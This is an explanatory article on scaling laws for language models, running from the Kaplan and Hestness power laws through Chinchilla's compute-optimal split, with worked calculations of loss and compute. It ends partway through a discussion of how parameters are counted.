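# Scaling laws for language models, and why scale is the baseline for other ways of improving them

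## What a scaling law measures

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. To find one, researchers train a series of models of different sizes, measure how badly each predicts text that was absent from its training data, and fit a curve to the results. The curves have been smooth enough that a developer can train small models cheaply, extend the curve, and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, wrote that this moved the development of large models from trial and error towards engineering, where a developer can work out the cost of a result in advance and weigh it against the benefit.

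### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Training sets have since grown to trillions of tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

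The network's parameters are adjustable numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its units. They start out random. During training, the network predicts the next token of a real text. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already includes the token to be predicted.

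The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives the next token, "Paris", a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.5, which is 0.69 nats. The loss would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and zero at a probability of 1. If the model were confident in a wrong token and gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would be 4.6.

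Scaling laws predict the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over all the tokens of a test text, of the negative log of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the three probabilities above belonged to three successive tokens, their average loss would be 1.80 nats. The model would have the same loss if it had given each correct token a probability of e^(−1.80), or 0.165, which is about one in six. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

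No model can reduce the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is" many names are possible, and even a larger network cannot reliably predict which one the writer chose. The loss that remains for this reason is called the irreducible loss, and Ganguli and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate in advance.

Losses are also comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens the same way. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer predictions per page, but each one is harder. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to report the loss in bits per byte of text, a measure that does not depend on the tokens.

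### Counting the computation

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A simple formula gives the total for most language models.

Nearly all the parameters are in large matrices, and the network processes a token by multiplying these matrices by the list of numbers that represents the token. The computer multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. A network with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations for a forward pass, the computation that produces one prediction.

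Training needs a backward pass as well, which calculates how the loss would respond to small changes inside the network. Each parameter again multiplies one input, and the calculation has to find two things about that multiplication. It needs the effect of the parameter on the loss, in order to adjust the parameter, and the effect of the input on the loss, in order to carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each costs another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. Forward and backward together come to 6N, and for D tokens of training text

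C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Take a network with 48 layers, each 1,600 numbers wide, the shape of the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI published in 2019. Kaplan and colleagues give the parameter count of such a network as roughly 12 × layers × width², here 1.47 billion. Their default schedule ran for 250,000 updates, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, which makes 131 billion tokens. Training this network on that schedule takes 6 × 1.47 billion × 131 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations every second would need 13 days. (Kaplan and colleagues use this machine-day as their unit, the petaflop/s-day.)

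The dataset held only 22.9 billion tokens, so the 131 billion come from almost six passes over the same text. D in the formula counts the tokens the model processes, which equals the size of the dataset only if training goes through the text once.

The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters of the table that turns tokens into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. The formula also ignores the work of comparing the tokens of a passage with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. For the network above, this adds about 5%. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, this work becomes the larger part of the computation once a passage is more than eight times as long as the network is wide, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. In "mixture-of-experts"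 models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, N has to mean the parameters active for a given token, not the much larger total.

### The stages of training and use

This formula covers the computation used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token over a broad body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

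Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the better ones, as judged by human preferences or, for mathematics and code, by an automatic check of correctness.

Inference means running the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, so each token the model reads or writes takes about 2N operations, a third of what training uses per token. For the 1.47-billion-parameter network, that is about 3 billion operations. The total grows with the length of the output, so "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use much more compute. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 100-token answer uses roughly a hundred times the compute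 of one that gives the answer directly.

The original scaling laws describe only pre-training, which accounted for most of the improvement in language models in 2020. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A formula for pre-training loss does not include the effect of either one.

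### Loss, benchmark scores and capability

A lower loss means better prediction averaged over all of the test text, including commas, names and legal boilerplate. People usually want to know how well a model does particular tasks. A benchmark measures this with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, but its score can stay the same while the loss improves. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and a model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong option stays at 0.4. The loss on the correct option falls by 0.4 nats, but the model still picks the wrong option, so its score doesn't change.

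Whether someone can give the system a piece of work and get it done is even further removed from loss. By late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests and worse in real conditions. Some of the test questions had appeared in training data, and many benchmarks cover only a narrow set of tasks. Going from a forecast of loss to a forecast of usefulness therefore takes at least two more steps, each of which adds uncertainty.

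### Power laws and exponents

Most scaling laws are power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by some constant always multiplies the output by another constant. If ten times the data cuts the loss from 4.0 to 3.6, the next tenfold increase cuts it to 3.24 and the one after that to about 2.92. Each step multiplies the loss by 0.9, and each costs ten times as much data as the last. In symbols,

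L = a × D^(−α),

where a is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − α log D, which is the equation of a straight line. This is why researchers plot loss against data on axes where each equal step is a multiplication by ten. A power law appears on such a "log-log" plot as a straight line, α is its steepness, and anyone with a ruler can extend it.

If the line stayed straight forever, the loss would approach zero, which is impossible for real text. So the line has to flatten at some point, and adding the irreducible loss to the formula as a constant accounts for this.

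A developer can use the exponent to estimate how much more data or computing the next improvement will take. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published the first broad set of exponents for modern neural networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, and for each portion searched for the network that made the fewest errors on a separate test set. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law in the amount of data. The table gives the exponents without their minus signs; the last two columns are calculated from them and ignore any irreducible error.

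| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Fall in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word (loss) | 0.066 | 14% | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character (loss) | 0.094 | 19% | about 1,600 times |
| Translation (share of wrong tokens) | 0.128 | 26% | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition (share of wrong characters) | 0.299 | 50% | about 10 times |
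| Image classification (share of wrong first guesses) | 0.309 | 51% | about 9 times |

Language has by far the flattest lines, but the rows use different measures of error, so one should not read too much into the ranking. Changing the measure can change the exponent. When Hestness and colleagues counted an image network's answer as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488 for the same networks and pictures.

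Theory had predicted steeper lines. Work going back to Amari and colleagues in 1992 had derived exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2 under idealised assumptions, and with an exponent of 0.5, four times the data would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the exponents they measured were smaller.

They also found that better designs moved the line down without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. For predicting characters, a different training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5% at every data size and barely changed the slope. At an exponent of about 0.095, lowering the loss by 5% through data alone would take roughly 1.7 times as much training text. Because the lines are parallel, this factor is the same for small and large datasets.

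The power law did not hold at every dataset size. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did no better than chance, which for 1,000 categories is a loss of 6.9 nats. The errors of language models trained on the largest portions of the data drifted above the straight line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor tuning, and further tuning did close much of the gap. The straight line therefore describes well-tuned networks, and a researcher who expects one has a reason to keep tuning until it appears.

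Their curves had one input, the amount of data. The best network also grew with the dataset (for word prediction, ten times the data called for about five times the parameters), but they had to find it by a fresh search at every size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put both inputs into one formula. In the notation used here, and with L standing for whichever measure of error applies, its core is

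L ≈ a/D^α + b/N^β + c.

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited model size, and c is the error that remains however large both become. If N grows while D stays fixed, the second term approaches zero and the error levels off at a/D^α + c, so a larger model then gains almost nothing without more text. An outer function, which the paper adopts for convenience, keeps the predicted error of very small models at the level of random guessing.

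Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, with 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size for each and at most six constants to fit. For the harder test of extrapolation, they fitted the constants on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, using only networks with up to a sixteenth of the full parameter count and up to an eighth of the pictures. They then predicted the error of every larger combination and were off by 4.5% on average. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a text dataset of 100 million words, they were off by 0.5% on average.

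These models were small even for their time. The largest language model had 41 million parameters, and the training settings stayed the same at every size, so the results could not show whether the formula would hold at a thousand times the scale. Rosenfeld and colleagues did recognize that, because training compute is proportional to N × D, they could use the formula to find the combination of model size and data that reaches a given error with the least compute.

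Kaplan and colleagues extended this work to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They measured how loss depends on model size, data and compute, and some of the trends they found span more than seven orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues later argued that a developer can predict a large model's loss and still fail to foresee which specific tasks the model will be able to do.

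## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained them on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from WebText2, which contains 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated favourably, and held back another 660 million tokens for testing. They also varied the networks' depth and width, the length of the passages and the amount of text per update to find out which of these choices mattered.

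### One scarce factor at a time

Kaplan and colleagues fitted three separate laws. Each describes the loss when one quantity is scarce and the others are plentiful.

To isolate model size, they trained each network on the full dataset until its loss had almost stopped falling. The losses followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

The formula gives a loss of 4.0 nats for a network with a million parameters and 2.4 nats for one with a billion. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by about 5%. The constant 8.8 × 10¹³ is the number of parameters at which the formula would give a loss of 1 nat.

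For data, they took a single network of about 700 million parameters and trained it on smaller and smaller portions of the text, ending each run when the test loss stopped improving:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.

A billion tokens gives 2.8 nats, and doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%.

Compute is harder to isolate, because the same budget can train a small network for a long time or a large one briefly. For every budget the team picked out the size that did best. They also adjusted the budgets to remove the waste that comes from putting too much text into each update. The result was

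L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050,

with C in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day gives 2.66 nats, ten give 2.37 and a hundred give 2.11, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Without the adjustment the exponent was 0.057, but Kaplan and colleagues advised using the adjusted line for predictions.

The evidence covers eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. Within those ranges, a power law fitted much better than a logarithm. Kaplan and colleagues left some networks out of the fits, including those with a single layer, because the loss dropped noticeably between one layer and two. None of the formulas has a constant for irreducible loss. The researchers accepted that the trends must flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

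### When one factor holds back the others

In practice both the network and the text are limited. For that case Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [ (6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D ]^0.103.

The constants differ a little from those above because this fit covers both factors at once. As in Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula, each term disappears when its factor is unlimited. The loss then follows a power law in the other factor, with exponent 0.74 × 0.103 = 0.076 for N and 0.103 for D.

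The larger term is the bottleneck. For a billion parameters and 100 million tokens, the first term is about 3,500 and the second is 180,000, so even an infinitely large network, which would remove the first term, would lower the loss by only 0.2%. The table gives the loss, in nats per token, that the formula predicts for nine combinations of parameters and tokens.

| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
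|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.65 | 3.34 | 3.30 |
| 100 million | 3.51 | 2.96 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 3.48 | 2.79 | 2.42 |

From the top left, increasing only the parameters 100-fold cuts the loss by 5%, and increasing only the data 100-fold cuts it by 10%. Increasing both 100-fold cuts it by 34%.

As the network grows, the two terms in the formula stay in the same ratio if the data, D, grows in proportion to N^0.74. A network eight times as large therefore needs roughly five times as much text (8^0.74 ≈ 4.7). Hestness and colleagues had instead found in their experiments that the data had to grow faster than the network.

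If the text does not keep up, the network overfits: it learns peculiarities of the training text that do not recur in new text. Kaplan and colleagues measured overfitting as the percentage by which the test loss exceeds the loss the same network would reach with unlimited data. This percentage depended almost entirely on the ratio N^0.74 / D. Retraining the same network from different random starting values changed its loss by about 0.02, and to keep overfitting below that level they estimated that

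D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74.

For a billion parameters this comes to about 23 billion tokens, which was their whole dataset, so their largest networks overfitted slightly. The fit was poor for the smallest subset of the text, about 20 million tokens, which a network went through in only 40 updates. They also used one fixed setting of dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. A better setting might change the constants.

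### Shape, architecture and other kinds of text

The formulas include N but not the arrangement of a network's parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues found hardly affects the loss. A network 6 layers deep and 4,288 numbers wide came within 3% of the loss of one 48 layers deep and 1,600 wide, though their ratios of width to depth differ by a factor of about 20. Only networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions clearly departed from the trend. However, when the team counted the table that turns tokens into numbers as part of N, networks of different depths appeared to follow different trends.

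The type of network matters more. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, on the same text as the transformers. The LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones, where a good prediction depends on something much earlier. Transformers that reuse the same parameters several times did slightly better than ordinary transformers for a given number of parameters, but slightly worse for a given amount of compute.

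The team trained the networks on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and tested whether what they learned carried over to books, Wikipedia and a general sample of the web. Losses were higher on these texts than on WebText2, but they fell as the networks grew, and the gap stayed nearly constant. A network's loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2, with no visible further effect from its depth or length of training.

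### Larger networks learn from less text

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the loss during training. For a network with plenty of data, after S updates,

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76.

The first term is the loss the network would reach with unlimited training. The second shrinks as training goes on, and its constants are the same for networks of every size. (S here is the number of updates the run would take with very large batches of text, so one has to convert an actual count first.)

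Suppose the target is a loss of 2.85 nats. A network with 100 million parameters can never get below 2.80, so it approaches the target slowly and needs about 117,000 updates. A network with a billion parameters could eventually reach 2.35, and it passes 2.85 after about 5,200 updates. If both networks use the same amount of text in each update, the larger one reaches the target with 22 times less text. Each of its updates takes ten times as much compute, but it needs less than half as much compute in total.

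Kaplan and colleagues found that a very large network needed almost 100 times less text than their smallest networks to reach the same loss. They admitted that the formula fits the curves imperfectly, and it fails at the very start of training.

### How much text to process per update

The training algorithm adjusts the parameters once per batch of text. It uses the batch to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, because a few passages are a poor sample of the dataset. A larger batch averages out the noise, and many chips can share the work, so training takes fewer updates and less time. Once the gradient is accurate, making the batch even larger mostly wastes compute.

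The critical batch size marks the turning point. Kaplan and colleagues took a formula for it from earlier work by McCandlish and others. If S is the number of updates and E the number of tokens processed to reach a given loss,

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1,

where S_min is the fewest updates that could possibly suffice and E_min the fewest tokens. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. Say the minimums are 10,000 updates and 10 billion tokens, which makes the critical batch a million tokens. Training at that batch size takes twice both minimums, 20,000 updates and 20 billion tokens. Someone in a hurry could finish in 11,000 updates, but would have to process 110 billion tokens.

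Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depended on model size only through the loss. It was about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and 1.1 million at 3 nats, doubling with every 13% fall in loss. They also found that the gradient noise scale, which measures how noisy the gradient is relative to its strength, roughly predicted the critical batch size.

Later work supports part of this. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale in language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters and found that it was similar across model sizes at the same loss. But it tended to underestimate the critical batch size for language and image generation. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the usual simplified version of the noise scale can be too low by orders of magnitude. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025)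 instead measured the critical batch size directly, on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. At both sizes it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' formula it keeps rising as long as the loss falls.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size grew with the amount of training data but barely changed when only the model grew. If loss alone set the critical batch size, it should have risen with model size too, because a larger model trained on the same data has a lower loss. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since researchers set the critical batch size at different levels of waste. The formula relating S to E also implies that the smallest possible batch always uses data best. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that this conflicts with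 practice. In his fit, the best batch size grows by a factor of about 3.7 for ten times as many tokens and does not depend on model size.

### Dividing the compute, and where the laws collide

Because larger models need less text to reach a given loss, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a larger model. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. By these fits, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Nearly all the extra text should go into larger batches, because the number of updates grew only as C^0.03.

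"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" calculated that training is most efficient if it stops while the loss is still about 10% above the level the network would eventually reach. Compared with stopping at 2%, which the paper took as usual practice, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. A network between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute, so developers don't have to hit that size exactly.

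"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." Later experiments showed that this advice gives too little of the compute budget to data. A relevant caveat in the paper's appendix is that the researchers had not tried higher learning rates in runs that stopped early, although short runs may tolerate them. They also said that they had no solid theory for any of the laws, and so could not say when to trust them.

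The laws contradict each other if extended far enough. Under the recommended split, data grows so slowly that the data law allows the loss to fall only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.05). The compute law therefore eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them must fail by that point. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. These numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might also mark the point where a model has extracted everything predictable from text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

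### GPT-3 as a test

OpenAI soon trained a model close to that scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million. Each of the eight was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training the largest took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, roughly a third of the compute at the estimated crossing.

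Brown and colleagues had followed the advice to favour size over data. Their model with about 3 billion parameters used roughly as much training compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million, because they trained it on far fewer tokens. They also used the gradient noise scale to help choose the batch size, which rose from half a million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for the largest.

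When OpenAI researchers plotted the loss of the GPT-3 models and six tiny ones against compute, the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. At GPT-3's compute, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats, and a line that OpenAI researchers later published for the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The two studies used different training text and passage lengths, so the match is less close than it looks. It is still a strong result for a formula fitted to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

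But the same laboratory ran both studies, with several of the same people. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced a large model called Gopher, reported a less favourable result. The loss followed a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher's loss was noticeably off that line. The gap varied with the test text. The law seemed to hold for a collection of books but was far off for a set of summaries. The paper offers two explanations, that Gopher had too little training or that the power law itself bends at this scale. The first would fit the joint formula, in which making a network larger helps less and less if the amount of data doesn't keep up.

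### Images, video and mathematics

Nothing in the three laws refers to words, so they might hold for any data that a transformer can read as a sequence. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained transformers to predict the colour values of an image one at a time, the successive pieces of a compressed video, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. They also trained models on images paired with captions. In every domain the loss fitted

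L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α,

where x is model size or compute. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which Kaplan and colleagues had not been able to detect in text. The rest is the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove.

| Data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Irreducible loss, nats per token | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (from the earlier studies) | 0.070 | 0.048 | not detectable | C^0.73 |
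| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.13 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 2.64 | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2.21 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.95 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | C^0.69 |

Language again seems to improve most slowly, but its exponents aren't directly comparable with the others, because they describe the whole loss rather than only the reducible part. If some of the loss on text is irreducible, the reducible part must be falling faster than the exponent of 0.048 suggests.

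Henighan and colleagues were most surprised by the last column, which shows that the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain. This seemed to confirm the advice to use extra compute mainly for larger models. But they had used similar training schedules throughout, so a flaw in the method could have affected every row. The data law and the compute law also contradicted each other for images, as they had for language. Henighan and colleagues suggested that the compute line would bend to join the data line as larger networks learned more efficiently, and that the best split between size and data might then change. Unlike the exponent, the best network shape varied by domain, with networks for images and mathematics about ten times narrower, relative to their depth, than those for language.

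On images of only 8 × 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of the irreducible loss, which is about 602 nats per image. The compute needed to get that close rises steeply with image size. By the fitted formulas, bringing the reducible loss down to 1 nat per image would take about 1,900 petaflop/s-days at 8 × 8 pixels, 17 billion at 16 × 16 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 32 × 32.

Henighan and colleagues interpreted L∞ as the unpredictability of the data itself, but a fitted constant can evidently reflect something about the models or the training instead. For mathematics, the true value must be zero because a problem determines its answer, yet the fits gave 0.14 or 0.28, depending on whether the team used compute or model size.

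The mathematics problems were also graded by difficulty, and the training set stopped at level 10. Larger models did better on the levels above that. But models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on them, so size helped only by lowering the training loss. Kaplan and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they tested their networks on unfamiliar text.

Finally, the team took the models that had learned to predict 32 × 32 images and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Above about 10 million parameters, the prediction loss was levelling off near its irreducible value, but the error in naming objects kept falling as a power law well beyond that size. Much of what a model needs to recognise an object therefore seems to come with the last small improvements in loss.

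## How to divide compute between model size and data

After GPT-3, developers mostly spent extra compute on larger models, as Kaplan and colleagues had advised, and hardly increased the amount of training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, listed five of the largest models of the time:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
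|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that such models were far too large for their compute budgets. They estimated that developers should train on about 20 tokens per parameter and keep this ratio roughly the same as the budget grows.

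### Three estimates of the best split

The team trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best split in three ways.

For its first estimate, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained each model size four times, with training lengths that spanned a factor of 16. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute. At each of 1,500 compute values, the paper picked the run with the lowest loss, then fitted power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs. Both model size and token count grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

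For the second estimate, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and used each one to train models of many sizes. A very small model gets plenty of text but lacks the capacity to learn from it, and a very large one uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. For each budget, the final loss plotted against the logarithm of model size therefore forms a U-shaped curve. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. The best sizes grew as C^0.49 and the matching token counts as C^0.51.

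The third method fitted one formula for the loss to all the final results and gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data.

Kaplan and colleagues had found exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data. With equal exponents, ten times the compute should go to a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. By the first method, a model with a billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion needs 205 billion, and one with a trillion needs 21 trillion tokens and about 220 times Gopher's compute. The second method gave similar exponents on a different collection of web text (0.50 for model size) and on code (0.53).

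Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two laws directly at 10²¹ operations. The optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' law and 2.86 billion under the first of the new methods. Hoffmann's team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The two sizes differ by a factor of only 1.6 at this budget, but that ratio grows by a factor of 1.7 with every tenfold increase in compute.

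### The loss formula and its optimum

The formula from the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. It has the same form as the core of Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula, with E as the irreducible loss, then a term for limited model size and a term for limited training.

To find the best split for a budget C, substitute D = C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown:

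L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β.

A larger N shrinks the second term and increases the third. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In other words, at the best split a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

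If α and β are equal, both powers are ½ and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. If β is smaller than α, as in this fit, the data term falls more slowly than the size term, so the amount of text has to grow faster than the model.

For Gopher's budget, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the formula gives about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The first method gives 67 billion and 1.5 trillion. The methods give different sizes, but by any of them Gopher was at least four times too large.

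### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test the prediction, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule C = 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. A fuller count gives 6.3 × 10²³ for Gopher, so the two budgets are about equal. The table shows the loss, in nats per token, that the published formula predicts for each model.

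| | Irreducible loss | Size term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The data term in Gopher's loss is almost five times the model-size term, so Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size adds 0.03 nats to the loss, while training on 4.7 times as much text removes 0.09.

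A gain of 0.05 nats looks small, but Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on many benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, factual recall (64 worked examples) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (10 worked examples) | 43.7% | 66.7% |
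| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects and lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average was already above the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach in June 2023. It also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied documents. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on that result because Chinchilla's training text, four times as much as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the test documents.

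The comparison doesn't isolate the split between size and data. Chinchilla also had a newer training algorithm, a more precise stored copy of its parameters, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a slightly different mix of sources. The first two changes clearly lowered the loss when the team tested them on a model with 680 million parameters, so some of Chinchilla's advantage must come from better training methods. The team also had only this one pair of models at full scale, and trained Chinchilla only once.

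"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports that the best model size grew a little more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law predicts. If that continues, even the paper's own estimates of the best model size are too large at the highest budgets.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues found a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and treated losses measured partway through it as the results of shorter training. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended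 there. This made training on less text look less effective than it is.

Two later studies found that the schedule explains little of the difference. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of it to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann's team included it. For the Chinchilla family of models, Pearce and Song found that

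total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N here is the count without the table. At a billion parameters the table adds about 5%. At a million, the total is 5.7 million, so the table makes up most of the network. If N grows from one million to ten million, the total grows only about 3.5-fold, from 5.7 million to 20 million. In a study of small models, Kaplan and colleagues' count therefore exaggerates how fast model size is growing.

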